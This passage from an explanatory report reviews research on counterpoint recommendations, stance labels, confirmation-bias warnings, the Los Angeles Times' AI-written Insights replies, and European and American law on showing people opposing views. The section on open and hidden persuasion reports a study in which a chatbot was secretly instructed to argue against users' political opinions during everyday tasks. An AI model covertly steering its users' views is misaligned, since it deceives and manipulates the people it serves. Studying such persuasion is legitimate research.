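People changed their rating 27.4% of the time with the random version and 22.9% with the similar one, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who did usually moved towards the people whose answers they had read, and this effect was about equally strong in both versions. This is another sign that disagreement doesn't automatically cause backlash.

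Participants in the random version followed people whose views were further from their own, by an average of 1.55 points on the seven-point scale compared with 1.20. This could happen without any change in their tastes, although the University of Rochester's *Your social media feed is built to agree with you* describes people as becoming "more open to differing views". Suppose someone who answers 6 always follows the three people closest to her. If the site suggests people at 5, 6, 6 and 7, those she follows will be a third of a point away on average. If it suggests people at 1, 3, 5 and 7, she has to follow someone at 3, and the average rises to about 1.7 points. Participants in the random version still clearly preferred people who agreed with them, since those they passed over were 2.10 points away on average.

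### Opposing, civil or informative?

None of these experiments separates the effect of an opposing view from the effects of civility and information. *Add News* had the largest effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, but only a quarter of its stories were meant to come from left-leaning outlets and a quarter from right-leaning ones. If news made up the full 15% of a liberal's feed, fewer than four in every hundred posts would be added stories from right-leaning outlets. Most of the rest would come from the centre or her own side. The improvement in her feelings might come from those few posts, from the calmer tone of reliable news, or from seeing fewer other posts.

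The same problem affects *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*. Its ranking didn't account for which side a post came from, so it could have worked by showing people better posts from their opponents or by hiding attacks from their own side. Piccardi's experiment makes the second explanation plausible but doesn't rule out the first.

The results show designers of a counterpoint feature more clearly what to avoid than what to include. Hostile opposing posts are a poor choice if hostility is what damages people's feelings. Surprising posts aren't necessarily better, given the results of *Challenging Stereotypes*. Well-argued replies that many opponents like and few on the reader's own side reject look more promising, but the main evidence for them is Burton's small experiment with three posts.

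A cleaner experiment would add the same number of political posts to four groups' feeds: civil posts from their own side, hostile posts from their own side, civil posts from the other side, and hostile posts from the other side. If civil posts improved feelings equally whichever side they came from, there would be little reason to recommend opposing ones for that purpose, but if civil opposing posts did better, the opposing view would matter in its own right. Judging by the precision of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the experiment would need roughly 5,000 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.03 SD between two groups, compared with about 1,400 for each of the Challenge's rankers.

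## Do labels showing an item's side change what people read and think?

Levy's participants saw opposing posts without labels. Labeling a counterpoint recommendation could help people find the other side's arguments, help them avoid those arguments, or make them read an article less fairly because they know which side it comes from.

To measure these effects, researchers have to show the same items to some people with labels and to others without them. The 2026 experiments on news choice didn't include this comparison because every headline had a label.

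### Four kinds of label

Suppose a conservative newspaper publishes an article against school uniforms. A website could label it in at least four ways:

| Label | Possible wording | What the website needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Stance label | "Against school uniforms" | What the article argues |
| Source-slant label | "This newspaper leans right" | The newspaper's general politics |
| Confirmation warning | "This may only confirm what you already think" | What the article argues and what the reader thinks |
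| Explanation | "You're seeing this because you read an article in favour of uniforms" | Why the software chose the article |

The stance label and the source-slant label can be the same for every reader, but the confirmation warning only makes sense for someone who already opposes uniforms. If the website misjudges a reader's opinion, it may discourage her from reading an article that would have challenged her.

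Only the explanation gives a reason for showing the article. The Washington Post's "Counterpoint" heading gave a reason and was also a kind of stance label, since readers could see that the linked piece was there because it disagreed with the one above it. The callout in X's pilot gave a reason without naming a side.

### One label, two uses

Curious readers can use stance labels to find arguments they haven't heard, but committed partisans can use the same labels to skip everything they expect to disagree with.

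Suppose 100 people see a list of articles whose headlines don't make their side clear. Without labels, each person has a 40% chance of opening an opposing article. With labels, the chance rises to 60% for curious readers and falls to 20% for partisans. If there are 50 of each, the average stays at 40%, so an experiment that reported only the average would find no effect, even though the labels had changed everyone's behaviour. If 70 are partisans, the average falls to 32% (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60).

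In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, Liao and Fu (2014) found that indicators of a source's position helped readers who wanted accuracy. In *To Label or Not to Label*, Gao and colleagues (2018) found that stance labels may intensify selective exposure. Both results could hold if labels mainly help people do what they already wanted to do. Labels would then do the least for the one-sided readers Sunstein most wanted to reach.

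Many Americans expect that they would use labels to choose articles close to their own side. In *Political bias indicators and perceptions of news*, Bruchmann, Vincent and Folks (2023) asked people how likely they would be to choose articles labelled left, centre or right. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 4.55 | 4.99 | 3.73 |
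| Conservatives | 4.08 | 5.26 | 5.17 |

Companies that sell such labels hope readers will use them to balance their reading. These answers suggest that readers would stop reading items from the other side first. But the averages for the other side are close to the middle of the scale, so people weren't ruling it out, and what they predict they'll read may differ from what they click on.

### Labels on search results

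Search engines are convenient for testing labels because people choose from a list and researchers can record every click. In *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People*, Wu, Draws and colleagues (2023) built an imitation search engine and recruited 203 fluent English speakers online, without limiting them to one country. Each participant had a strong opinion on atheism, intellectual property rights or school uniforms. The researchers asked them to imagine that a friend had talked passionately about the subject over dinner and that they now wanted to find out more.

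One group saw ordinary search results. A second group saw a coloured label on each result, marking it as against, neutral or in favour, and an overview of all the labels at the side of the page. A third group saw the same labels, plus highlights on the words that had most influenced the software's choice of label. These highlights explain why a result has its label, but not why it is on the page.

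Wu and colleagues used the Shannon index to measure how varied people's clicks were. They multiplied each stance's share of a person's clicks by minus the natural logarithm of that share, then added up the products. Someone who clicks only on results against uniforms scores 0. Someone who clicks on two results against, one neutral and one in favour scores 1.04, and equal numbers of all three give the maximum, 1.10.

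A higher score on the index doesn't necessarily mean that people read more from the other side. Someone who opens one agreeing and one opposing result scores 0.69, and so does someone who opens one agreeing and one neutral result.

Labels made people's clicks more varied. On pages with neutral results in the top four places, the average score was 0.24 without labels and at least 0.55 with them. Scores rose less on pages with opposing results in those places. The highlighted words had no detectable effect beyond that of the labels.

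Much of the effect seems to come from people skipping neutral results. Without labels, people clicked on many of these, probably because the results were near the top and didn't look neutral. Once labels showed which results took a side, people opened more of those. This is useful for someone who wants to hear arguments, but it isn't the same as seeking out opposing views.

The labels had no detectable effect on opinions. People's answers moved by an average of 1.1 to 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, whichever version of the page they saw. These averages ignore the direction of the change, so they can't show whether people moved towards the other side or away from it.

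### The people who clicked on nothing

In *Navigating the Thin Line*, Cau and Tintarev (2024) ran a similar experiment with 257 people and the same three subjects. They ranked the results so that every page leaned slightly or heavily against the reader's opinion, and they showed stance labels to about half of the participants. On the heavily slanted pages, a larger share of clicks went to opposing results.

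The average diversity score was 0.43 with labels and 0.32 without. If labels had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear 2.6% of the time. Cau and Tintarev had set a strict limit of 0.63% because they were running eight tests, so the difference was not statistically significant.

They then excluded the 49 people (19%) who had searched but hadn't opened any results, and the effect of labels passed the strict test.

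This second result is weaker evidence than it looks. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so the labels must cause any later difference beyond chance. But people decide whether to click after seeing the labels. If the labels affect that decision, the people who remain in the two groups are no longer alike.

Suppose one group of 100 people sees labels and another group of 100 doesn't. In each group, 60 people are curious and have a diversity score of 0.6. The other 40 are reluctant and open at most one result, which gives them a score of 0. Without labels, everyone opens something and the average is 0.36. With labels, 20 of the reluctant people notice that the page goes against their views and leave without opening anything. If the researchers drop those 20, the average for the other 80 is 60 × 0.6 ÷ 80 = 0.45. The measured diversity is a quarter higher because the labels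 drove 20 people away, even though nobody read anything more varied.

Cau and Tintarev's experiment shows no clear sign of this. Of the 49 people who gave up, 37% had seen heavily slanted pages without labels and 28% had seen them with labels. Still, the researchers chose to remove these people after the planned test had not shown that the labels worked, which gave them a second chance to find an effect. Wu and colleagues also left out anyone who clicked on nothing, so the same problem could affect their result.

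A safer analysis would count everyone in the group they started in (an intention-to-treat estimate) and report separately how many people in each group dropped out. A news site would want both numbers, because a label may not be worth having if it makes some readers' choices more varied but drives others away.

Cau and Tintarev suspect that some people gave up because of backlash against the opposing results. One participant complained that many results "are labelled as 'Against' already", and thought this could influence people before they read the details. Others may have been satisfied with the headlines and summaries, since the task didn't require them to open a page, but the experiment can't distinguish between these reasons.

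Among the people who clicked, those with labels opened a larger share of agreeing results and a smaller share of neutral ones. This raised their diversity scores, but a counterpoint feature is meant to get people to read more opposing views. On pages that leaned against them, people seem to have used the labels partly to find their own side. That may be a sensible way to balance a slanted page. But an ordinary feed usually contains more like-minded than opposing content, so the same habit there would make people's reading more one-sided.

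### Warning people about results they agree with

Labels can also go on items that agree with the reader. *This Item Might Reinforce Your Opinion* (Rieger, Draws and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people with strong opinions searched for information on whether milk is healthy, homework is useful, people should become vegetarian or students should wear uniforms. Each person saw 12 results, six on each side.

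For one group, the researchers hid the four results that agreed most strongly with each person's views. They covered each result with a warning about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, and advice to choose another result. To see the hidden result, people had to click a button stating that they were aware of the risk. A second group got the same warnings over four random results, and a third group saw an ordinary page.

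Among the 282 people who opened at least one result, 58% of clicks on the ordinary page went to results that agreed with their views. That share was 34% when the researchers hid agreeing results behind warnings, and 54% when they hid random results instead. The researchers also asked people to mark results they would send to a relative who wanted to form an opinion. Agreeing results made up 66% of these on the ordinary page and 47% when agreeing results were behind warnings.

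People might have read the warning and decided to hear the other side, or they might just have avoided the extra click. Avoiding the click could have produced nearly the same result even if nobody had read the warning. Hiding four of the six agreeing results left eight in view, two agreeing and six opposing. About 10% of people's clicks went to hidden results. If people had spread the other 90% evenly over the eight visible ones, agreeing results would have received 0.10 + 0.90 × 2/8 = 32.5% of clicks, close to the actual 34%.

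A follow-up study, *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics* (Rieger, Draws and colleagues, 2024), separated the effect of the warning from the effect of hiding the result. The researchers divided 307 people into five groups and gave some of them the warning without hiding the result. The table shows the share of clicks that went to agreeing results in each experiment.

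| Search page | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 58% | 53% |
| Warnings on agreeing results, nothing hidden | Not tested | 41% |
| Warnings on agreeing results, results hidden | 34% | 34% |
| Warnings on random results, results hidden | 54% | 56% |

The warning alone came with a drop of 12 percentage points, and hiding the results added another 7. This suggests that many people respond to the message. But each group had only 53 to 67 people, so it is uncertain how much of the drop came from each cause. Judging by the margins of error, a 12-point drop would appear roughly 2% of the time if the warning did nothing, which is above the 0.5% limit the researchers had set because they were testing ten hypotheses.

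Hiding the marked results had a clearer effect on whether people opened them. Four of the 12 results carried a warning, so people choosing at random would have given them a third of their clicks. Results with a warning got 24% of clicks when they were visible and 12% when they were hidden. When they were hidden, 56% of people never pressed the button to reveal one.

People also seemed to pay attention to whether a warning made sense. A warning on a randomly chosen result didn't appear to put them off if they could see the result, but they avoided hidden results even when the researchers had chosen them at random. Rieger and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer warnings that help people think over obstacles that steer them without their noticing.

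Neither version had a detectable effect on how much people changed their opinions. The 2024 experiment also provides a warning for similar studies, because opinions weakened even among the 104 people the researchers had left out for not opening any results. Their opinions weakened by 1.0 point on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.8 among people who had opened at least one result.

Reading the articles therefore can't explain the change. Headlines and summaries may have had some effect, but the experiment admitted only people who started with strong opinions. Someone who answers 7 the first time can't go any higher the second, so small random changes in these people's answers tend to move them toward the middle. The changes of about one point in Wu's experiment, which also selected people with strong opinions, may have the same cause.

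Unlike a counterpoint label, a confirmation warning can lead people to read the other side without marking any article as coming from an opponent, so it doesn't remind readers of the division between two camps. But the site has to tell people that their own preferred reading is the problem, and over months of use they might find that more irritating than an occasional link to a different view.

### Does a label change how people judge an article?

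A label may change how people read an opposing article once they open it. They might trust it less, or notice slanted language they would otherwise have missed.

Bruchmann and colleagues tested this in two American experiments. They used labels from NoBias, a browser extension that estimates an article's political slant from its wording. These labels are similar to source-slant labels, but the software rates the article rather than the outlet. They presented every article as coming from the same small regional newspaper so that people wouldn't react to a familiar name.

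In the first experiment, 352 liberals and conservatives read a neutral article about Abraham Lincoln's assassin, seaweed on Florida's beaches or the housing market. The researchers randomly labelled the article as left-leaning, right-leaning or centrist, or gave it no label. The labels didn't change how biased people thought the article was. Liberals found articles labelled as right-leaning less credible than unlabelled ones (4.64 against 5.24 on a seven-point scale), but the overall effect of labels on liberals wasn't statistically significant.

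In the second experiment, 533 people read articles with a real slant, on subjects such as abortion and businesses that refuse to serve same-sex couples. Some people saw the correct label, some saw a false "centre" label, and others saw none. Again, the labels didn't affect how biased people thought the articles were, and liberals' distrust of articles labelled as right-leaning didn't reappear.

The false label's one effect was to make left-leaning articles seem more credible. People rated their credibility at 5.19 when the label put them in the centre, compared with 4.86 when it was correct and 4.84 when there was no label. They also thought the false label was more accurate than the correct one. Right-leaning articles didn't show this pattern, so it may be a chance result. If it is real, a labelling mistake could do more harm than a correct label does good, because a false "centre" label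 makes a slanted article look reliable.

Spinde, Jeggle and colleagues (2022), in *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?*, compared three ways to help people notice bias. In August 2020, they gave 985 people in the US an article about abortion or gun laws from *Breitbart*, *HuffPost* or *The Washington Post*, without naming the source. Each person got some, all or none of these aids:

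- a message before the article, advising people to beware of biased coverage and giving an example
- highlights on slanted words and sentences in the article, with a short explanation when the reader pointed at one
- a bar after the article, showing where its source stood between left and right

The message and the highlights both made people rate the article as more biased, though the effects were small. The message accounted for about 1% of the differences between people's ratings and the highlights for about 2.5%. The left–right bar had no clear effect on these ratings.

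The bar made people slightly better at telling which side an article was on, as did the other two aids. So people understood the label, but knowing an article's side didn't help them notice unfair language in it. A fair article can take a side, so a label that gives only the side doesn't show whether the article is fair. The bar also came after the article, when people had already formed an impression.

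Liberals saw more bias in conservative articles than conservatives did, and vice versa, and this gap was about the same with or without the aids. How well the article matched the reader's politics accounted for about 11% of the differences in ratings, several times as much as the message or the highlights. Readers of a counterpoint feature will therefore probably judge the opposing article more harshly than their own side's, and labels are unlikely to correct this. But the labels didn't widen the gap either, which is some reassurance for anyone who fears that naming an article's side will cause readers to dismiss it.

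The aids also had no general effect on people's opinions about abortion and guns. But liberal articles didn't move people to the left compared with conservative ones, so there was no persuasion for the aids to strengthen or weaken.

### Open and hidden persuasion

A platform could avoid the problems of labels by presenting opposing arguments without them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something similar with a chatbot. The researchers paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they divided 3,160 participants into three groups.

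For the next eight weeks, in August and September 2026, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was supposed to raise the subject only when it fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

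The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. On whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero effect.

It would be a mistake to conclude that disclosure makes an argument more persuasive. The two groups' experiences also differed in several other ways:

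| | Hidden arguments | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Who received them | 60% of the group heard about basic income at least once | Everyone who did the final conversation |
| Typical length | 54 words mentioning basic income in each relevant conversation | 212 words |
| Style | A passing remark, at most once in a conversation | A sustained argument |
| When researchers measured opinion | Up to eight weeks after the remarks | Immediately after the conversation |

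Velez and colleagues could partly correct for two of these differences. The estimated effect was 0.068 SD among people who received the hidden arguments because of the experiment, and 0.14 SD among those who had a natural opening for the subject in the day before the final survey. The second estimate is less reliable because people's own behaviour determined who was in the group. Both are well below 0.36, but the length and force of the open conversation could explain the remaining gap.

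A smaller test from the same project also suggests that hiding the purpose isn't what made the arguments weak. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid people to spend a whole conversation discussing social media with the chatbot. The chatbot had hidden instructions to be positive about social media with some people, and it gave others both sides. The positive version moved opinion by 0.17 SD, and about 0.10 SD remained three weeks later.

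The experiment does show that people can recognise persuasion and still change their minds. Compared with people who had chatted about autumn, those in the open conversation were much more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, but they still moved a long way towards its position. This is encouraging for counterpoints, since readers of an article labelled as a different view also know it is meant to challenge them. But a chatbot can answer a person's objections one by one, which an article can't.

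People who had used the chatbot with hidden instructions were also slightly more likely to find it biased and to think it was trying to persuade them. They were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 SD in each case. However, they used it as much as the control group during the experiment, when the researchers were paying them. A platform that added opposing views to a feed without labels might face a similar reaction if users noticed.

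A clean test of disclosure would give everyone the same argument at the same moment and vary only the label. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports an experiment much closer to this. More than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, labeled as written by either AI or a human expert. Most people believed the labels, but the labels did not change how persuasive the messages were.

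A label naming the author may still affect how people feel about the other side. Research described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* found that people were more open to an opposing message when they believed AI rather than a person had written it. They were also less hostile towards the other side and more willing to share counterarguments and look for more of them. People may find it easier to listen when a message doesn't seem to come from an opponent. If so, a label that draws attention to the argument could work better than one that highlights the person or party behind it. But neither set of experiments tested a label showing the argument's political side.

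### From a search page to a feed

None of these experiments put labeled counterpoints into people's ordinary feeds for weeks or months. The search experiments lasted a few minutes, and most of their participants were looking for information on one subject. Someone scrolling through a feed hasn't asked for either side of an argument and may not want to read either.

People may also get used to labels. Rieger and colleagues raised this possibility in 2021, but could observe people only during a single session. Over a month, people might stop noticing a "different view" label, learn that everything under it annoys them, or learn that the recommended articles are worth reading. A short experiment would not detect any of these changes.

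The labels in these studies were also more accurate than those in a live feed would be. Wu's software scored 0.72 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but the researchers showed people only correctly labelled results. Cau and Tintarev did the same. A live feed adds new articles every minute, and nobody removes the mistakes before readers see them. A reader who finds an article from her own side under the heading "a different view" learns that the heading is unreliable and may then ignore it when it is right.

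## Who decides what counts as the other side, and can it be required?

In the search experiments, researchers removed incorrect labels before anyone saw them. That is harder for a newspaper that publishes new columns every day, as the *Los Angeles Times* found in March 2025 when it began using software to write opposing views for its opinion pieces.

### A newspaper automates the reply

Patrick Soon-Shiong, a medical entrepreneur, bought the paper in 2018. In autumn 2024 he stopped it from endorsing Kamala Harris for president, and he told Fox News that giving only one side would create "an echo chamber". On 3 March 2025, *A letter to readers* (Soon-Shiong, 2025) introduced Insights, a feature for some columns, reviews and other pieces written from a point of view. Clicking a button showed readers where the piece stood on the political spectrum, a summary of its argument, and different views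 on the topic with sources. Soon-Shiong wrote that AI, not the editorial staff, generated all this.

Some of the software's replies did not address the columnist's argument. Associated Press' *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025) describes a piece in which Matt Lewis argued that callousness was central to Donald Trump's second administration. The software generated the counterargument that limits on birthright citizenship and refugee admissions would protect American workers. This defends the policies, but someone could accept it and still think the administration was callous.

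The best-known failure of the LA Times feature came within a day of its launch. Gustavo Arellano had written that the city of Anaheim should not forget the Ku Klux Klan's role in its past. The software added, under the heading "Different Views on the Topic", that local histories sometimes present the 1920s Klan as "white Protestant culture" responding to change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement". The paper removed the text a few hours after a *New York Times* reporter noticed it, according to The Decoder's *LA Times AI tool lasts just one day before generating sympathetic view*.

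Many news stories left out the end of the sentence, "minimizing its ideological threat". The full sentence describes people playing down the Klan. Arellano said the software "actually got that right", because people in the area had done this. In TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter*, the managing editor, Hector Becerra, said the note didn't defend the Klan but its backwards phrasing led people to misread it.

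Readers were almost certain to misread the note because the software put it under the heading "Different Views". Arellano had complained that Anaheim preferred to forget, and the note supported that complaint, but the heading made it look like a rebuttal.

Reilly's *The LA Times' new AI tool sympathized with the KKK* reports other mistakes from the first day. The software labelled a column by the Republican commentator Scott Jennings as centrist, although it made right-leaning points about Trump's response to the Los Angeles wildfires. The software's reply left out Trump's threat to withhold federal aid from the city. A review by Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, found weak sources, duplicate citations and citations that didn't support the point. Soon-Shiong said people did some checking but couldn't check every reply in real time. He called the Klan episode "a good lesson" and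 said removing the note showed the paper had checks and balances.

The paper kept Insights on other opinion pieces. In April 2025 Becerra told staff that it had "moved on" from a separate "bias meter" that Soon-Shiong had wanted. TheWrap later clarified that the paper had never launched the meter, although CNN had reported that it did. The Los Angeles Times page describing the feature, *L.A. Times Insights*, was still online in July 2026, but that doesn't prove new columns were still getting replies. The paper didn't answer when the Associated Press asked how readers were responding, so nobody outside the paper knows whether Insights broadened anyone's reading.

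### Replies to settled facts

A system that always supplies a different view will sometimes make a well-established fact look more disputed than it is, a problem called false balance. If 95 of every 100 specialists accept a finding and each article about it carries one reply, readers will see an even split. To reflect what specialists think, a site would need only one reply for every 19 articles.

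The best answer is to limit counterpoints to questions of value. Whether a vaccine causes autism is a question of fact, but whether schools may require the vaccine also depends on how much weight people give to parents' freedom and other children's safety. A columnist can accept everything scientists know about the vaccine and still offer a real counterpoint by arguing against compulsory vaccination.

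Insights produced a second reply to Arellano, in which critics argued that dwelling on the Klan "distracts from Anaheim's identity as a diverse city". How much a city should commemorate the ugly parts of its past is a question of value on which reasonable people disagree. An editor applying this rule could have kept that reply and dropped the one about what kind of movement the Klan was.

But most political columns mix facts and values. An argument about rent control depends on how rent control affects the housing supply as well as on what tenants deserve. Someone also has to decide which facts are settled, and may decide too soon. A strict ban on factual counterpoints would have kept readers from seeing the Ground News story that COVID-19 might have come from a laboratory. A looser rule would allow factual counterpoints that include evidence and state how many specialists agree, but only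 someone who knows the subject could apply it.

Restricting counterpoints to values doesn't settle which values are acceptable. Reuver and colleagues think that some views, such as those that are explicitly anti-democratic or incite hatred or violence, perhaps shouldn't be recommended, but they leave open how to identify them. Euronews (2025) describes an example from Insights. LZ Granderson had written a column criticising the Trump administration for removing LGBTQ+ imagery and education from government bodies, and the software generated the counterpoint that, according to conservative advocates, such visibility promotes "toxic normalization". Some readers will see this as hatred, and others as a fair summary of what an influential movement believes. The newspaper has to choose between informing readers of that movement's views and sparing gay readers an insult.

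### More than two sides

Reuver and colleagues point out that most software for detecting viewpoints in the news comes from research on American articles, and that this research often sorts them into Democratic and Republican views. A two-way split doesn't suit countries with many parties, such as the Netherlands, where 15 parties won seats in parliament in 2023.

A voter might want higher taxes on the rich and less immigration. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), she is at −0.6 on the economy and 0.6 on immigration, so her average is 0 and she looks like a moderate. One party is at −0.6 on both subjects and another is at 0.6 on both. Each is 0.6 away from her average, so software that compares averages has no basis for treating either one as her opponent. Comparing one subject at a time shows that the second party disagrees with her about taxes and the first about immigration.

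The problem arises in the United States as well. Lewis calls himself a Reagan Republican and once worked for the conservative *Daily Caller*, but Insights labelled his column "center-left", he guessed because he had criticised Trump. Software that uses a single scale can easily misclassify disloyalty to a party's leader as disagreement with the party's ideas.

A site can avoid much of this by matching replies to the claim in an article and offering several. The Dutch experiment with Blendle did something similar. But software can still miss positions. Reuver and colleagues note that a model trained on labelled examples can recognise only the viewpoints people included in those examples. If every training article is for or against a new motorway, the model has no category for the view that the money should be spent on buses.

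### Who gives out the labels?

Even with good categories, people disagree about what belongs in them. The ratings company AllSides rated 33 *Los Angeles Times* pieces and placed more than a third of them further left than Insights had. Its chief executive, John Gable, argued that the Insights ratings made the paper look more balanced than it was. AllSides sells competing tools and had advised the paper until February 2025, so it had an interest in finding fault, but no neutral standard could show whose ratings were right.

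Gable's solution is to have people from across the political spectrum rate articles without knowing the source, and then average their ratings. This keeps a few insiders from deciding the rating, but it also means that an article's label can change when public opinion does.

Mariel Garza, who resigned as the paper's editorials editor over the Harris decision, told the Associated Press that such labels could offend both readers and writers. Benton (2025), in *There’s another reason the L.A. Times’ AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*, argues that they make opinion pieces less persuasive by "increasing the cost of changing your mind". A conservative who starts to agree with a column may stop when she sees it labelled left-wing. This is plausible, but in the American experiments with NoBias, labels mostly didn't affect how people judged articles. Only the false "centre" label did, so the mistake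 with Jennings's column is more worrying than the label on Lewis's.

One remedy is for a site to publish its criteria for labels such as "center-left" and let writers challenge the labels they get, so that people can at least argue about a rule instead of guessing at a motive. A site can also keep the counterpoint but replace its political label with the position it takes, since "against rent control" is much easier to check than "leans right". Lewis liked his counterpoints, which he called "very fair", and thought only the label was meaningless.

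Human editors could choose the replies, as they did long before newspapers had software. They would probably have noticed that the Klan note supported the column it was meant to answer, and they can decide that a column needs no reply. Paul Thornton, the paper's former letters editor, thought that hiring more journalists would improve its opinion pages more than Insights would. But editors cost more than software and can handle far fewer articles. They can be accused of bias too. Soon-Shiong had complained that his own editorial board "veered very left", so he probably wouldn't have seen its choice of opposing views as neutral.

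Experiments also involve these judgements. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues relied on outside experts' ratings to decide which news outlets were credible.

### Steering people without asking

Counterpoint recommendations are meant to change what people read for the good of society, which those people may not have asked for. Critics of nudges say this can disrespect people's autonomy, which Reuver and colleagues define roughly as the ability to think critically about their aims and options and then make their own decisions.

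Secretly steering readers isn't acceptable just because every feed steers people, whatever the goal. Defenders of counterpoints can argue that posts have to appear in some order, and that ranking them by expected clicks influences readers just as much as ranking them by variety. That would mean only that counterpoints are no worse than the usual ranking.

Reuver and colleagues think it matters how a site influences people, as well as whether it does. If a news site tells readers that it is trying to broaden their reading and how, they can take that into account when deciding whether and how to use it, so a nudge can respect their autonomy. The researchers admit that sites are rarely fully open or fully secretive, so the problem doesn't disappear.

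They also ask whose interests a nudge serves. To choose an article that challenges a particular reader, a site needs a profile of her politics, which it could also use to sell her something or promote a candidate. A site doesn't need that profile if it matches replies to the article, as Insights does.

Insights does fairly well on openness, since readers had to click a button to see a reply and the paper told them AI wrote it. There is more disagreement about whose interests it served. Critics accused Soon-Shiong of trying to win Trump's favour, which Soon-Shiong denied. The Wall Street Journal's *Billionaire Puts His Stubbornness Into L.A. Times Turnaround Effort* (2026) reports that he called for critical pieces to carry rebuttals and asked to review columns before publication. If a paper adds replies to criticism but not to praise, it favours the people its columnists criticise, even when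 every reply is accurate. Readers can't see an owner's motives, but a paper could publish its rule for adding replies and the number it adds to columns from each side.

The most direct way to respect readers is to let them decide. A site could let them turn counterpoint recommendations off and keep them off, or choose between ready-made recommenders with different goals. Reuver and colleagues take the second idea from earlier research. A reader might pick a recommender that challenges her on Sunday and one that summarises the day's events on Monday.

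The drawback of letting people switch counterpoints off is that those with the most one-sided reading may be the first to do so. Reuver and colleagues recognise this tension between giving people control and nudging them. When Liu's team gave people sliders, the recommendations those people received became no more varied. Showing counterpoints by default and making them easy to turn off is a reasonable compromise, because it reaches people who don't mind an opposing view but would never look for one.

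### What European law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives users information and choice, and leaves what they see largely to them and the platforms. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters their recommenders use and any options for changing them. Platforms must also give the reasons for the parameters' relative importance, but according to Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, they don't have to list every parameter or reveal each one's weight. A platform could therefore comply by saying it considers likes, replies and watch time, without disclosing that a reply counts far more than a like.

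Article 38 applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's interests. A chronological feed of posts from accounts the user follows would qualify.

How easy this option must be to use is still in dispute. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a case that the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta. Facebook and Instagram users could choose a feed without profiling, but the apps switched back to the profiled feed whenever users reopened them or moved to another section. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choice and make the option easy to find. The judges thought that having to choose repeatedly caused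 "choice fatigue" and infringed users' autonomy.

Meta changed its apps for most Dutch users in January 2026. In March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order, a preliminary injunction, in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026). The court also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, Fabbri reports. Meta then appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which had not ruled by the end of July. The European Commission, the main enforcer of the Act against the largest platforms, had not issued guidance on this duty by then.

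Neither article requires a platform to show people a range of opinions, although *EU*, published by the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 while the law was in draft, had called for such "exposure diversity". The Act comes closest in Articles 34 and 35, which require the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks to media pluralism and public debate, among other things. Changing a recommender is one way to reduce a risk, so a platform could show counterpoints, but it could also choose another measure.

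The right to avoid profiling also limits what kind of counterpoint could be required. A platform that infers someone's politics to show her the other side is profiling her, so it would have to leave such recommendations out of the version of its feed that doesn't use profiling. That version could still show a reply below an article to everyone who reads it.

Choosing a chronological feed may reduce the number of opposing posts someone sees. In the 2023 experiment on X, Democrats' chronological feeds had a smaller share of conservative posts than their algorithmic feeds.

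### Could the United States make counterpoints compulsory?

American broadcasters had to follow a rule of this kind for almost four decades. In 1949 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, set out the fairness doctrine. Stations had to cover controversial public issues and give contrasting views a reasonable hearing. Their programming had to be fair as a whole, but they didn't have to give each side equal time or air a reply straight after the original programme.

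The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). A Pennsylvania radio station had broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused to give him free time to reply. The Court ruled for the FCC, reasoning that there were fewer frequencies than people who wanted to broadcast, so the government could require licence holders to share their frequencies. It also held that the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of the station. The FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine in 1987 because it had concluded that the doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversial subjects. Sunstein worried that requiring websites to link to their opponents would have the same effect.

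*Red Lion* is a weak precedent for websites, because anyone can start one without taking a frequency from somebody else. *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) is closer. A Florida law gave political candidates the right to a free and equally prominent reply when a newspaper attacked them. The *Herald* criticised Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature, and refused to print his replies.

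The Court unanimously struck down the Florida law. It reasoned that a newspaper that must print a reply whenever it criticises a candidate may criticise less. It also reasoned that the law would interfere with the editors' choice of what to publish even if a reply cost the paper nothing. This second reason matters more online, where space is almost free. A law requiring the *Los Angeles Times* to add an opposing view to each column would very probably fail for the same reason.

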